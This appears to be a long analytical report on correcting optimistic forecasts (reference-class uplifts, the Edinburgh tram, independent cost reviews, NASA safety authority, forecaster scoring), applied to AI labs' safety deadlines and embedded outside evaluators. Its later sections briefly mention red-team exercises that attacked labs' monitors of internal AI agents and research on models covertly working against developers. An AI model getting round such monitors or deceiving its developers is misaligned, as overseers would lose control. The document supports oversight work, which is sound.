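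Forecasters who extrapolate from a trend must still choose which trend to use, just as they would have to choose a reference class. Kokotajlo notes that people forecast AGI from trends in world economic output, computing power and the performance of language models, and these trends give different forecasts. The result also depends on the date from which the trend is measured. If models can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that length doubles every seven months, they will be able to do tasks that take a working month of 160 hours in about 26 months. If it doubles every four months, as a shorter and more recent stretch of data might suggest, they will reach that point in about 15 months.

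Trends can also speed up or slow down. On the index of test scores that METR used in its assessment, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the later improvement. An assessor could partly guard against this by using a reference class of similar past trends and checking how often they sped up or stalled.

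A safety project has no progress to extrapolate from when it begins, but it soon does. If the team planned to finish 40 tasks in 24 months and has finished 5 after 6 months, it is on course to take 48 months. That estimate is better evidence than data from past dam projects, provided the remaining tasks are no harder than the first five. Teams often do the easy tasks first, so the lab should probably treat 48 months as a minimum.

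## Reference-class forecasting in practice

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for turning a chosen set of past cases into a date or a budget. Britain has required it for large public projects since 2003. It probably makes budgets more realistic when people apply it honestly, but the best-known evidence for it is weaker than it looks, and planners can easily find reasons to reject the result.

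### The procedure

Flyvbjerg describes three steps, and deciding how much risk to accept makes a fourth.

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the percentage by which each project overran, and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. Without hard evidence that it is safer or riskier than the others, treat it as an ordinary member of the class.
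4. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and read off the percentage to add.

An optimism-bias uplift is a percentage added to an estimate based on how far past projects overran, so forecasters don't have to predict which problems will occur. If 80 percent of past projects overran by 60 percent or less, adding 60 percent to the estimate leaves a 20 percent chance of exceeding the new total.

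*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) follows these steps for a planned underground store in Switzerland. The analysts gathered cost records for 22 waste stores, 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines. They found no statistical difference between the overruns of the stores and the power plants, but the mines had overrun less, so they dropped the mines. Half of the remaining 216 projects overran by 67 percent or less, and 80 percent overran by 202 percent or less. On those figures, the store needs a budget of about 14 billion Swiss francs for an even chance of staying within it and about 25 billion for an 80 percent chance, compared with the official estimate of 12 billion.

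The weak step is pooling waste stores with power plants. Only 11 of the stores were for high-level waste, and a test on so few projects would detect only a very large difference. Since power plants make up 90 percent of the class, the result is mostly a forecast of how far a power plant would overrun. The foundation that paid for the study had already called for a bigger safety surcharge. Even so, the official contingencies of 23 to 46 percent look low, because the typical high-level store overran by 40 percent.

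### Correcting a single estimate

An uplift raises every estimate in a class by the same percentage. Kahneman and Tversky's correction, which cut the editor's sales forecast from 12,000 copies to 8,800, also depends on how much the forecaster's own judgment is worth:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average).

Here *r* is the correlation between past forecasts of this kind and what happened.

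A forecaster who uses only this formula can still be badly wrong, because a correlation doesn't measure an error that everyone shares. The thesis students in Buehler's experiments predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, yet their predictions correlated with their actual times at 0.77. Applying the formula to the average prediction gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks short. The students should have added the usual overrun to their predictions before moving them toward the average. British uplifts add the overrun but don't move the predictions toward the average.

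### Britain's uplifts

In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials that appraisers had a "demonstrated, systematic, tendency" to be too optimistic, and that they should adjust estimates of cost, time and benefits using data from past projects. A review the Treasury had from the consultancy Mott MacDonald found that 50 large public projects cost on average 38 percent more than expected. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and another consultancy, Cowi, to build reference classes for transport projects. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted money for transport projects had to take the resulting cost uplifts into account.

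The first rail class had 46 projects, only three of them British. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) enlarged it to 355, 18 of them British. The table gives the uplifts for a project at final approval.

| | 2004, even chance of staying within budget | 2004, 80% chance | 2020, even chance | 2020, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% |
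| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% |

A metro line with a base estimate of £300 million would have needed these budgets in 2004:

- For an even chance, 300 × 1.40 = £420 million.
- For an 80 percent chance, 300 × 1.57 = £471 million.

(Flyvbjerg prints £504 million for the second figure, apparently by mistake.) With the 2020 uplifts, the same line would need £357 million or £480 million. When the class grew, the uplift for an even chance fell by half, while the uplift for an 80 percent chance hardly changed. The 2004 class was therefore a decent guide to how large a railway's overrun could be, but a poor guide to the typical overrun.

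The 2020 revision also covers projects at earlier stages of approval. Its rail uplift for an 80 percent chance is 60 percent at final approval, 77 percent one stage earlier and 121 percent at the earliest stage. The two earlier figures are 17 and 61 percentage points above the final-approval figure, and these differences are the same for roads, for bridges and tunnels, and for buildings. The consultants therefore seem to have estimated the effect of stage once and added it to every class, so the early figures are less reliable than the size of the classes suggests.

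Flyvbjerg recommends the even-chance uplift for a funder with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. This works only if the overruns and savings are about the same size. With a fat tail the overruns are larger, so the funder needs to add the average overrun instead of the typical one. Suppose a department funds ten railways with base estimates of £100 million each and adds the even-chance uplift of 19 percent, for a total of £1.19 billion. The average overrun in the 2020 rail class is 30 percent, so the department should expect to spend £1.30 billion. It would be £110 million short, and probably more, because the consultants left out the most extreme 5 percent of projects at each end when they calculated that average.

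### Tests of accuracy

The most encouraging result comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which covers 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. They went over budget by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent in Mott MacDonald's review. The British government had aimed for half of its projects to stay within budget, and 62 percent did. American agencies, which used a different method and aimed for 70 percent, kept 53 percent of 68 projects within budget.

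The fall from 38 to 5 percent is much less impressive than it sounds. The earlier projects were public works of many kinds, while 35 of the later 39 were roads, and roads in Flyvbjerg's older data overran by only about 20 percent. Park also counts contingency as part of the budget, so adding an uplift shrinks the overrun even if the final cost stays the same. A road estimated at £100 million that ends up costing £120 million is 20 percent over budget. If the department adds the 15 percent uplift, the budget is £115 million and the same road is only 4 percent over. This could account for the whole improvement in roads without anyone estimating better or building more cheaply.

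That would still be a kind of success, since the uplift is meant to set a budget the project can meet. But 39 projects are too few to measure it well. Their overruns varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −8 to 18 percent. If the true chance of staying within budget were 50 percent, a result of 62 percent or better would come up about one time in ten. Park's sample also leaves out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. The clearest finding is that the Americans fell well short of their own target.

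In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference-class forecasting with two common methods, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, on the same projects. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random costs for each part of a project and adds them up, while earned value management extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time.

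It is unclear how much data the comparison used. The 2020 revision describes 56 construction projects and reports that the narrowest class, projects from the same company, gave the best cost forecasts. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 studies, describes the data as coming from a single construction project. A result from one project would be very weak evidence, however many other projects made up the reference classes.

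Bayram and Al-Jibouri used a better method in a Turkish study. They calculated uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 finished buildings and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made cost estimates more accurate, and reference-class forecasting did best before the buildings had been designed. After the design stage, simple regression and another statistical method did better. This makes sense because a planner with a finished design knows much more about how the building differs from the average one.

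Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of transport projects in Iceland that found no clear reason to adopt the method, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. If there is little bias to remove, an uplift can make a good estimate worse. Some of the evidence for the method is also very weak. The 2020 revision cites as support a study of nine offshore wind farms, which found that adding 15 percent to the budget and 30 percent to the schedule made a new wind farm more likely to meet both, but adding money and time for any reason would do that. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the revision, also makes these forecasts for clients, including the Swiss one.

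There is little evidence from outside construction, but it is relevant to AI labs, which often forecast events rather than budgets. In a study of 399 political forecasters, those trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate than the rest, and using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the improvement.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low because the project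 was at such an early stage.

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the planners of the city's tram network then reduced the correction in two steps. In 2005 they classed the tram as "standard" civil engineering, which had a starting uplift of 44 percent, a figure based on three road projects. Light rail belonged in the "non-standard" class, where the starting uplift was 66 percent. The planners then cut the uplift from 44 to 24 percent because they had made progress in managing 237 risks on their list.

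In 2006 the planners dropped the uplift and relied on a simulation of their own risks. By December 2007 the simulation supported an allowance of 15 percent, which they described as 90 percent certain to be enough. In the 2004 rail data, that level of certainty required an allowance of 68 percent. The planners believed that their contracts would pass most of the risk to the builders and bring optimism bias close to zero, although Mott MacDonald had attributed only 2 percent of the bias to procurement.

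The tram went over budget by 52 percent in real terms, or roughly £260 million on a budget of about £500 million.

Whether the full uplift would have covered this overrun depends on whether the 52 percent is measured from the base cost or from the £498 million budget, which included £49 million of contingency. If it is measured from the base cost, the 57 percent uplift for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget would have been just enough. If it is measured from the budget, the tram cost about 69 percent more than its base estimate, and even the 68 percent uplift for a 90 percent chance would have fallen slightly short. The 40 percent uplift for an even chance would have been too small in either case.

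The official guidance was partly to blame. For a project this far advanced, it called for an allowance equal to the average risk in the planners' simulation plus 6 percent of the total. The planners wrongly claimed that their 90 percent figure was more cautious than this formula. For the two phases of the tram together, they had allowed £51.6 million, while the formula gives £72.6 million. But even £72.6 million is only about 14 percent of the base cost, so planners who followed the guidance exactly would still have been far too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that the 6 percent was too low.

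Flyvbjerg helped design the uplifts, so he isn't a neutral judge of people who ignored them, but the damaging numbers come from the planners' own documents. He and Budzier also found that the planners handled risk much as other British projects of the time did. That makes Park's comparison harder to interpret, because Park treats every British project after 2003 as having used reference-class forecasting, and some of them may have used it the way Edinburgh did.

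### How people respond to an uplift

Edinburgh's planners argued the uplift down after receiving it, but planners could also offset it in advance by lowering their estimates. If a city wants its railway to appear to cost £100 million and knows the Treasury will add 40 percent, it can submit an estimate of about £71 million. The uplift was calculated from estimates by planners who didn't expect one, so that data can't show how much planners will do this.

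Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how much this kind of gaming matters. Flyvbjerg argued that the method has little potential where planners mislead on purpose, because they don't want an accurate forecast, and that penalties and independent checks have to come first. Kahneman told Park that the method should reduce deliberate bias too, because it relies directly on past outcomes, provided that an independent agency does the checking. Their views are closer than they sound, since both rely on somebody outside the project. The Edinburgh case supports Flyvbjerg's caution, because the past outcomes were available but the project's own team decided which of them to count.

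A larger budget can also raise the cost of a project. Builders have a saying that reserves get spent because they are there. In the 2004 rail class, half of all projects needed an uplift of 40 percent or less, so a £100 million railway with a budget of £157 million has an even chance of finishing with at least £17 million to spare. Managers who know this have less reason to haggle with contractors. If they spend the money, it may later enter the records as an overrun, because the 2020 revision measures overruns from the base estimate without contingency. A generous uplift could therefore raise the next one. Flyvbjerg recommends tight contracts and incentives to control costs alongside the uplift.

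### Applying it to a safety deadline

A lab could use the procedure for deadlines now, at least for safety work that resembles ordinary software. The 2020 revision's class of IT projects contains 1,318 projects from around the world. The median project finished on time, and 80 percent finished no more than 58 percent over schedule. If a lab expects a system of filters and logs to take 12 months, it would keep that schedule for a 50 percent chance of finishing on time and allow 19 months for an 80 percent chance.

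The revision's 36 British IT projects imply much longer times. Their median delay was 51 percent, which would make the same system take 18 months. An 80 percent chance of finishing on time would require allowing for a 140 percent delay, which brings the total to 29 months. The consultants regard fewer than 20 projects as too few for a proper forecast. The British class exceeds that minimum but is still too small to estimate long delays precisely. If 20 percent of all projects exceed some delay, a sample of 20 will usually contain between one and seven that do. A lab would do better to record every safety deadline it sets, including those for work it later abandons, until it has a few dozen of its own.

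How much risk of delay to accept depends on what the lab will do if the safeguard is late. If it will hold back the model until the filters work, a delay will lose it money and market share, and an even chance of finishing on time may be tolerable. If it will release the model on a fixed date regardless, an 80 percent chance is too low, because one time in five the model will be released without working filters.

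The lab also has to keep its staff from using up the extra time just because they have it. It could give the team a 12-month target and tell the people who schedule the release to plan for 19 or 29 months.

Reference-class forecasting relies on a record of similar past cases, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The method might eventually help with questions about smaller failures, such as how long problems go unnoticed, once there are many more cases than the four delays known from Anthropic's disclosures.

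## Independent review and other ways to correct optimistic estimates

Edinburgh's planners had a reasonable correction for optimism but reduced it, because the people who wanted the tram also decided how much of the correction to accept. Some governments avoid this by getting a second estimate from someone who gains nothing if the project is approved. Other procedures let the same people make the estimate but try to improve their judgment. In the second half of 2026, two AI labs began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. This resembles getting a second estimate, but the outsiders have much less power.

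### Second estimates of cost and time

Since 2000, Norway has required an outside review of the budget for large public projects before parliament approves the money. Consultants chosen by the Ministry of Finance analyze the costs independently. They report one figure that the project has a 50 percent chance of staying within and another with an 85 percent chance. Parliament usually sets the limit near the higher figure. The agency running the project has to aim for the lower one, and it can't spend the difference without its ministry's approval.

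Samset and Volden (2013) found that 32 of the first 40 reviewed projects finished within parliament's cost limit. If each project had the 85 percent chance the consultants gave it, a result that low or lower would come up about one time in four, so their estimate was about right. But there was no control group, and a generous limit is easy to meet. Welde and Odeck (2017) also found that the costs of Norwegian road projects grew most before the budget review. By then a town usually wants the road too much for an accurate budget to change its mind. In 2005, Norway added an earlier review that covers the choice of project.

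The US Department of Defense has had an office for independent cost estimates since 1972, and a 2009 law strengthened it. The office estimates a weapon's cost from the costs of earlier weapons, while the team that wants to build it makes its own estimate. The independent estimate is meant to counter both honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation. Yet Arena and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2006) found that completed weapon programmes had cost on average 46 percent more than estimated at the start of full development. A 2006 report on military satellites by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, helps explain the overruns. Independent estimators had sometimes produced higher figures, but officials had used the lower ones.

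NASA asks projects for the chance of meeting both their budget and their launch date, which it calls a joint confidence level. Analysts attach costs and risks to each task in the schedule, simulate the project thousands of times and count the runs that meet both targets. Since 2009 NASA has generally wanted that share to be 70 percent. The joint figure matters because separate ones flatter a project. A plan with an 80 percent chance of meeting its budget and an 80 percent chance of launching on time has only a 64 percent chance of doing both if the two are unrelated. (They usually are related, since delays cost money, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

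The James Webb Space Telescope's 2011 plan had a joint confidence level of 66 percent, but the telescope launched in December 2021 instead of October 2018 and went about 10 percent over the 2011 budget. This one miss is weak evidence against the method, because about a third of plans at that confidence level should miss their targets. However, the simulation uses the project team's own list of tasks and risks, so it can repeat the team's optimism in an estimate that looks more precise, as the simulation for the Edinburgh tram did. Nobody has compared similar NASA projects with and without the requirement, so there is no good measure of whether it helps.

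A lab could use all three procedures for safety deadlines. For example, an outside team could estimate the dates by which the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap have a 50 and an 85 percent chance of being met. The team would have few earlier safety projects to work from, and the plan might change before the review was finished, so the review would have to be quick and repeated. The joint confidence level suits labs particularly well because their safeguards have to be ready before a model needs them. Suppose a lab sees a 70 percent chance that its safeguards will be ready by June, and a 70 percent chance that no model will need them before then. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both hold is only 49 percent.

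AI labs have no outside body, like Norway's Ministry of Finance, that can hold them to an independent estimate. Norway's reviewers have influence because parliament uses their figures. The Pentagon's estimators have less influence when officials can choose a lower estimate instead.

### A separate authority over safety

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The accident investigation board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This was meant to prevent people with a launch date to meet from gradually relaxing standards.

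NASA set up such an authority, then reorganised it in 2006 into separate reporting lines for engineers, safety officers and doctors, who could appeal a project manager's decisions to more senior officials. That June, the agency's chief engineer and its safety chief both voted against launching the Shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the Shuttle, the crew could wait on the space station for rescue, so the launch risked the vehicle but not their lives. The flight went well, but that is little evidence about whether the risk was worth taking.

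The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. At its earlier rate of one loss per 57 flights, it had a 68 percent chance of completing those flights without a loss, and NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the Shuttle in orbit. The case for a separate authority therefore rests mostly on plausible reasoning. Still, the separate authority produced a written objection from named people before the launch, which the engineers worried about Columbia did not achieve.

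A lab could adopt this reform more easily than a cost review, because it doesn't need a record of past outcomes. The lab could give its safety staff a separate budget and the right to hold a release. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final risk decision with the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release. Neither arrangement has a public record like Discovery's, which shows who objected and who overruled them.

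### Premortems, training and test questions

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member spends a few minutes writing down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, wanted to make it safe for people to voice doubts. The method also addresses the planning fallacy directly by making people think about what might go wrong, which Buehler's students had hardly done.

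A 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington measured how many and what kinds of reasons people gave for an event when they treated it as certain. Klein cited it in support of the premortem, crediting it with a 30 percent gain in correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but it did not test whether the reasons were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had people assess a plan for a flu epidemic and found that a premortem lowered their confidence more than other ways of criticising the plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and it may not be enough, since even the thesis students' worst-case estimates were too short on average.

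A premortem takes so little effort that a lab may as well run one before each release. If staff had imagined learning a year later that their filters had been off for months, they might have checked the contractor platforms. No one has shown, though, that premortems lead to more such discoveries.

The evidence for training forecasters is much better than the evidence for outside reviews or NASA's reforms, which nobody has tested with random assignment. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, co-led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour and covered base rates, common biases and averaging several estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more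 accurate than the untrained ones in each of the four years. Because the assignment was random, the training probably caused the improvement.

The gain is fairly small, and the tournament's questions were mostly about events within the next year. It should carry over to forecasts of a lab's deadlines and test scores, which can be checked about as soon. No one knows whether it improves estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

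Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method for weighting experts' estimates on questions whose answers nobody will know soon, such as how radioactive material would spread after an accident. The experts first answer perhaps ten test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow, and often no weight to the rest.

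Suppose the truth falls inside one expert's ranges nine times out of ten, and inside another's four times. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the second only about once in 6,800 tries, so the organisers would ignore the second expert's answers to the real question, however senior that expert was. (Cooke's actual formula also checks whether the middle estimates tend to be too high or too low.)

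The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the weights did no better than a plain average on questions they hadn't been fitted to. Colson and Cooke (2017) then held back some of the test questions in 33 later studies and found that the weights beat equal weights in most of those studies. Their finding is based on test questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that the best-scoring experts were right about the accident.

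Anthropic could have used this method in February, when it asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. It could also have asked them ten questions about what the model would manage on the next month's tasks. Comparing their predictions with the results would have shown whose judgment deserved more weight, and whether the staff as a group tended to overrate or underrate the model, which nobody could tell from the survey.

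### A scored record of staff forecasts

A lab doesn't need outside experts to start keeping score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. People get the best score they can expect by giving their honest probability. If an event really is 90 percent likely, a forecaster who says so can expect 0.09, while one who says 50 percent to look cautious will get 0.25.

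A hypothetical project leader forecast eight safety milestones. The last column shows what the score would be if every forecast were 30 percentage points lower.

| Milestone, due within the quarter | Forecast | On time? | Score | Score after taking off 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on every platform | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Monitoring covers all internal agents | 80% | No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
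| Outside test of the sandbox | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Searchable logs | 70% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Checks on contractor accounts | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| New access controls | 90% | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Test for deceptive behaviour | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Incident drill | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **80%** | **4 of 8** | **0.30** | **0.21** |

The leader scored worse than someone who had said 50 percent every time. The leader's forecasts averaged 80 percent, but only half the milestones were met. Subtracting that 30-point difference from each forecast lowers the score to 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. So the leader had some idea which milestones were less likely to be met, but was too optimistic about all of them. You couldn't tell this from knowing only that half the deadlines slipped.

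Eight milestones is a small sample. Even if the leader's probabilities had been exactly right, four or fewer milestones would have succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The 30-point correction was also calculated from the same eight results it improves, so the lab should test it on the next batch before trusting it. Twenty project leaders with eight milestones each would produce 160 forecasts in a quarter. A lab learns its results in months, whereas a railway takes a decade, so it can check its forecasts much sooner. But the work also changes quickly, and last year's record may be of little use once models do most of it.

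Someone other than the project leaders should choose the milestones, because the leaders would pick easy ones. A milestone that the lab abandons should count as missed. The lab could also score forecasts of smaller failures, such as whether staff will discover in the next quarter that a safeguard had been off for more than a month. Google's prediction markets suggest that people can learn from such feedback, because the more experienced traders bet against their colleagues' optimism. A record of these forecasts can't score a catastrophe estimate, but it would show whether the people making that estimate are usually too optimistic about their own safeguards.

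### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

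OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes work with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

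Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in labs' safeguards. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026, one at each lab. In each, one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises test for the most dangerous kind of optimism, overrating one's own safeguards, and don't require a record of past catastrophes.

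But OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a few models and selected records. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any further requests. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

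The rule about employees matters because frank conversations can reveal safety problems. Four of the regulator's representatives at Boeing knew about the pilot's slow response in the simulator, and an outsider could have learned of it by talking frankly with any of them. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

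### The comparison with bank examiners

American examiners work full-time inside the largest banks, and the law gives them powers that no AI evaluator has.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Agreed models, records and staff | Everything in the bank, by law, including testimony under oath |
| Publication | Own reports, with some redactions | Own reports, with redactions | Findings mostly secret, formal orders usually public |
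| Money | No payment, but free use of models | METR and Transluce unpaid | Largely fees that banks must pay |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Their agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers |

The row about money is a little surprising because national banks pay for their own examiners, while METR refuses payment. Bank examiners can still be tough because a bank can't choose its examiner, withhold the fee or end the visit, whereas a lab can do the equivalent of all three with an outside reviewer.

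METR's reports have the advantage of being public, unlike bank examination reports, which a bank's customers can't read. But the right to publish is less useful when the lab can remove the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is believable, and METR could at least tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material.

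Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may well be the most dangerous ones. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. If that is the committee OpenAI said could delay a release, then the assessors, who can't stop a release themselves, can raise concerns with people who can.

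Legal power isn't enough either. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by a unit in London while some 110 examiners worked inside the bank, none of them in that unit. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had spotted serious weaknesses but hadn't pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Bank-style supervision is therefore a weaker check than Amodei's critics assume, though still stronger than what Anthropic has delivered.

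### METR's independence

Gyges (2026) argues in the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's people are too close to Anthropic's, METR is too small, and Anthropic can dismiss it whenever it likes. The post appeared a month before Anthropic announced the team.

METR has disclosed much of the evidence for this itself. Gyges quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab employees. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside. The financial argument is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof anyone meant the money for METR. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. It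 does use a lot of free computing to run the labs' models, which would be expensive to buy. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably manage without one lab's goodwill.

Gyges exaggerates the problem of size. METR lists 27 technical staff, and six people for Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees is a higher ratio of examiners to employees than JPMorgan had. A better objection is that bank examiners check standard accounts against written rules, while METR has to invent its tests as it works.

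Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is the hardest problem to address, because it can affect METR's work without anyone making a threat. In its pilot with four labs, METR let any company leave silently before approving the release of its information. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Silent exits can also distort what the public sees. If five labs take part and the only one facing a bad finding leaves, readers see four good findings and don't learn that another lab took part.

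METR hasn't behaved like a captured reviewer, however. In November, a week after its staff had finished an assessment at Anthropic, METR published a review in which it said the company's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's position with the labs has also improved since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots under a confidentiality agreement, without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

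Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra argues that outside scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly to a lab. This is a sensible answer to Gyges, since nobody can stop METR's staff from having friends at Anthropic. It also means that every redaction makes it harder for outsiders to check METR as well as the lab.

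### What labs do with the findings

Even an accurate outside review can't correct a lab's estimates if the lab ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 outside evaluations of frontier models published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a slightly wider set of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

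The 86 percent figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. A company counted as responding only if it announced a specific fix and credited the finding that prompted it. Many fixes probably go unannounced, and some security holes are better left undescribed. Almost all these evaluations also came before labs let evaluators into their offices, so the figure isn't evidence about whether embedding evaluators works. It does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding changed anything, so a lab is free to overrate how well it has dealt with its problems.

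The researchers recommend formal rules for how companies respond to findings and how someone checks the repairs. American transport has a similar system. The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days, and the board publishes whether it finds the answer acceptable. A lab could promise the same for every finding by an embedded evaluator and set a date for each repair, which would also serve as a forecast that others could score.
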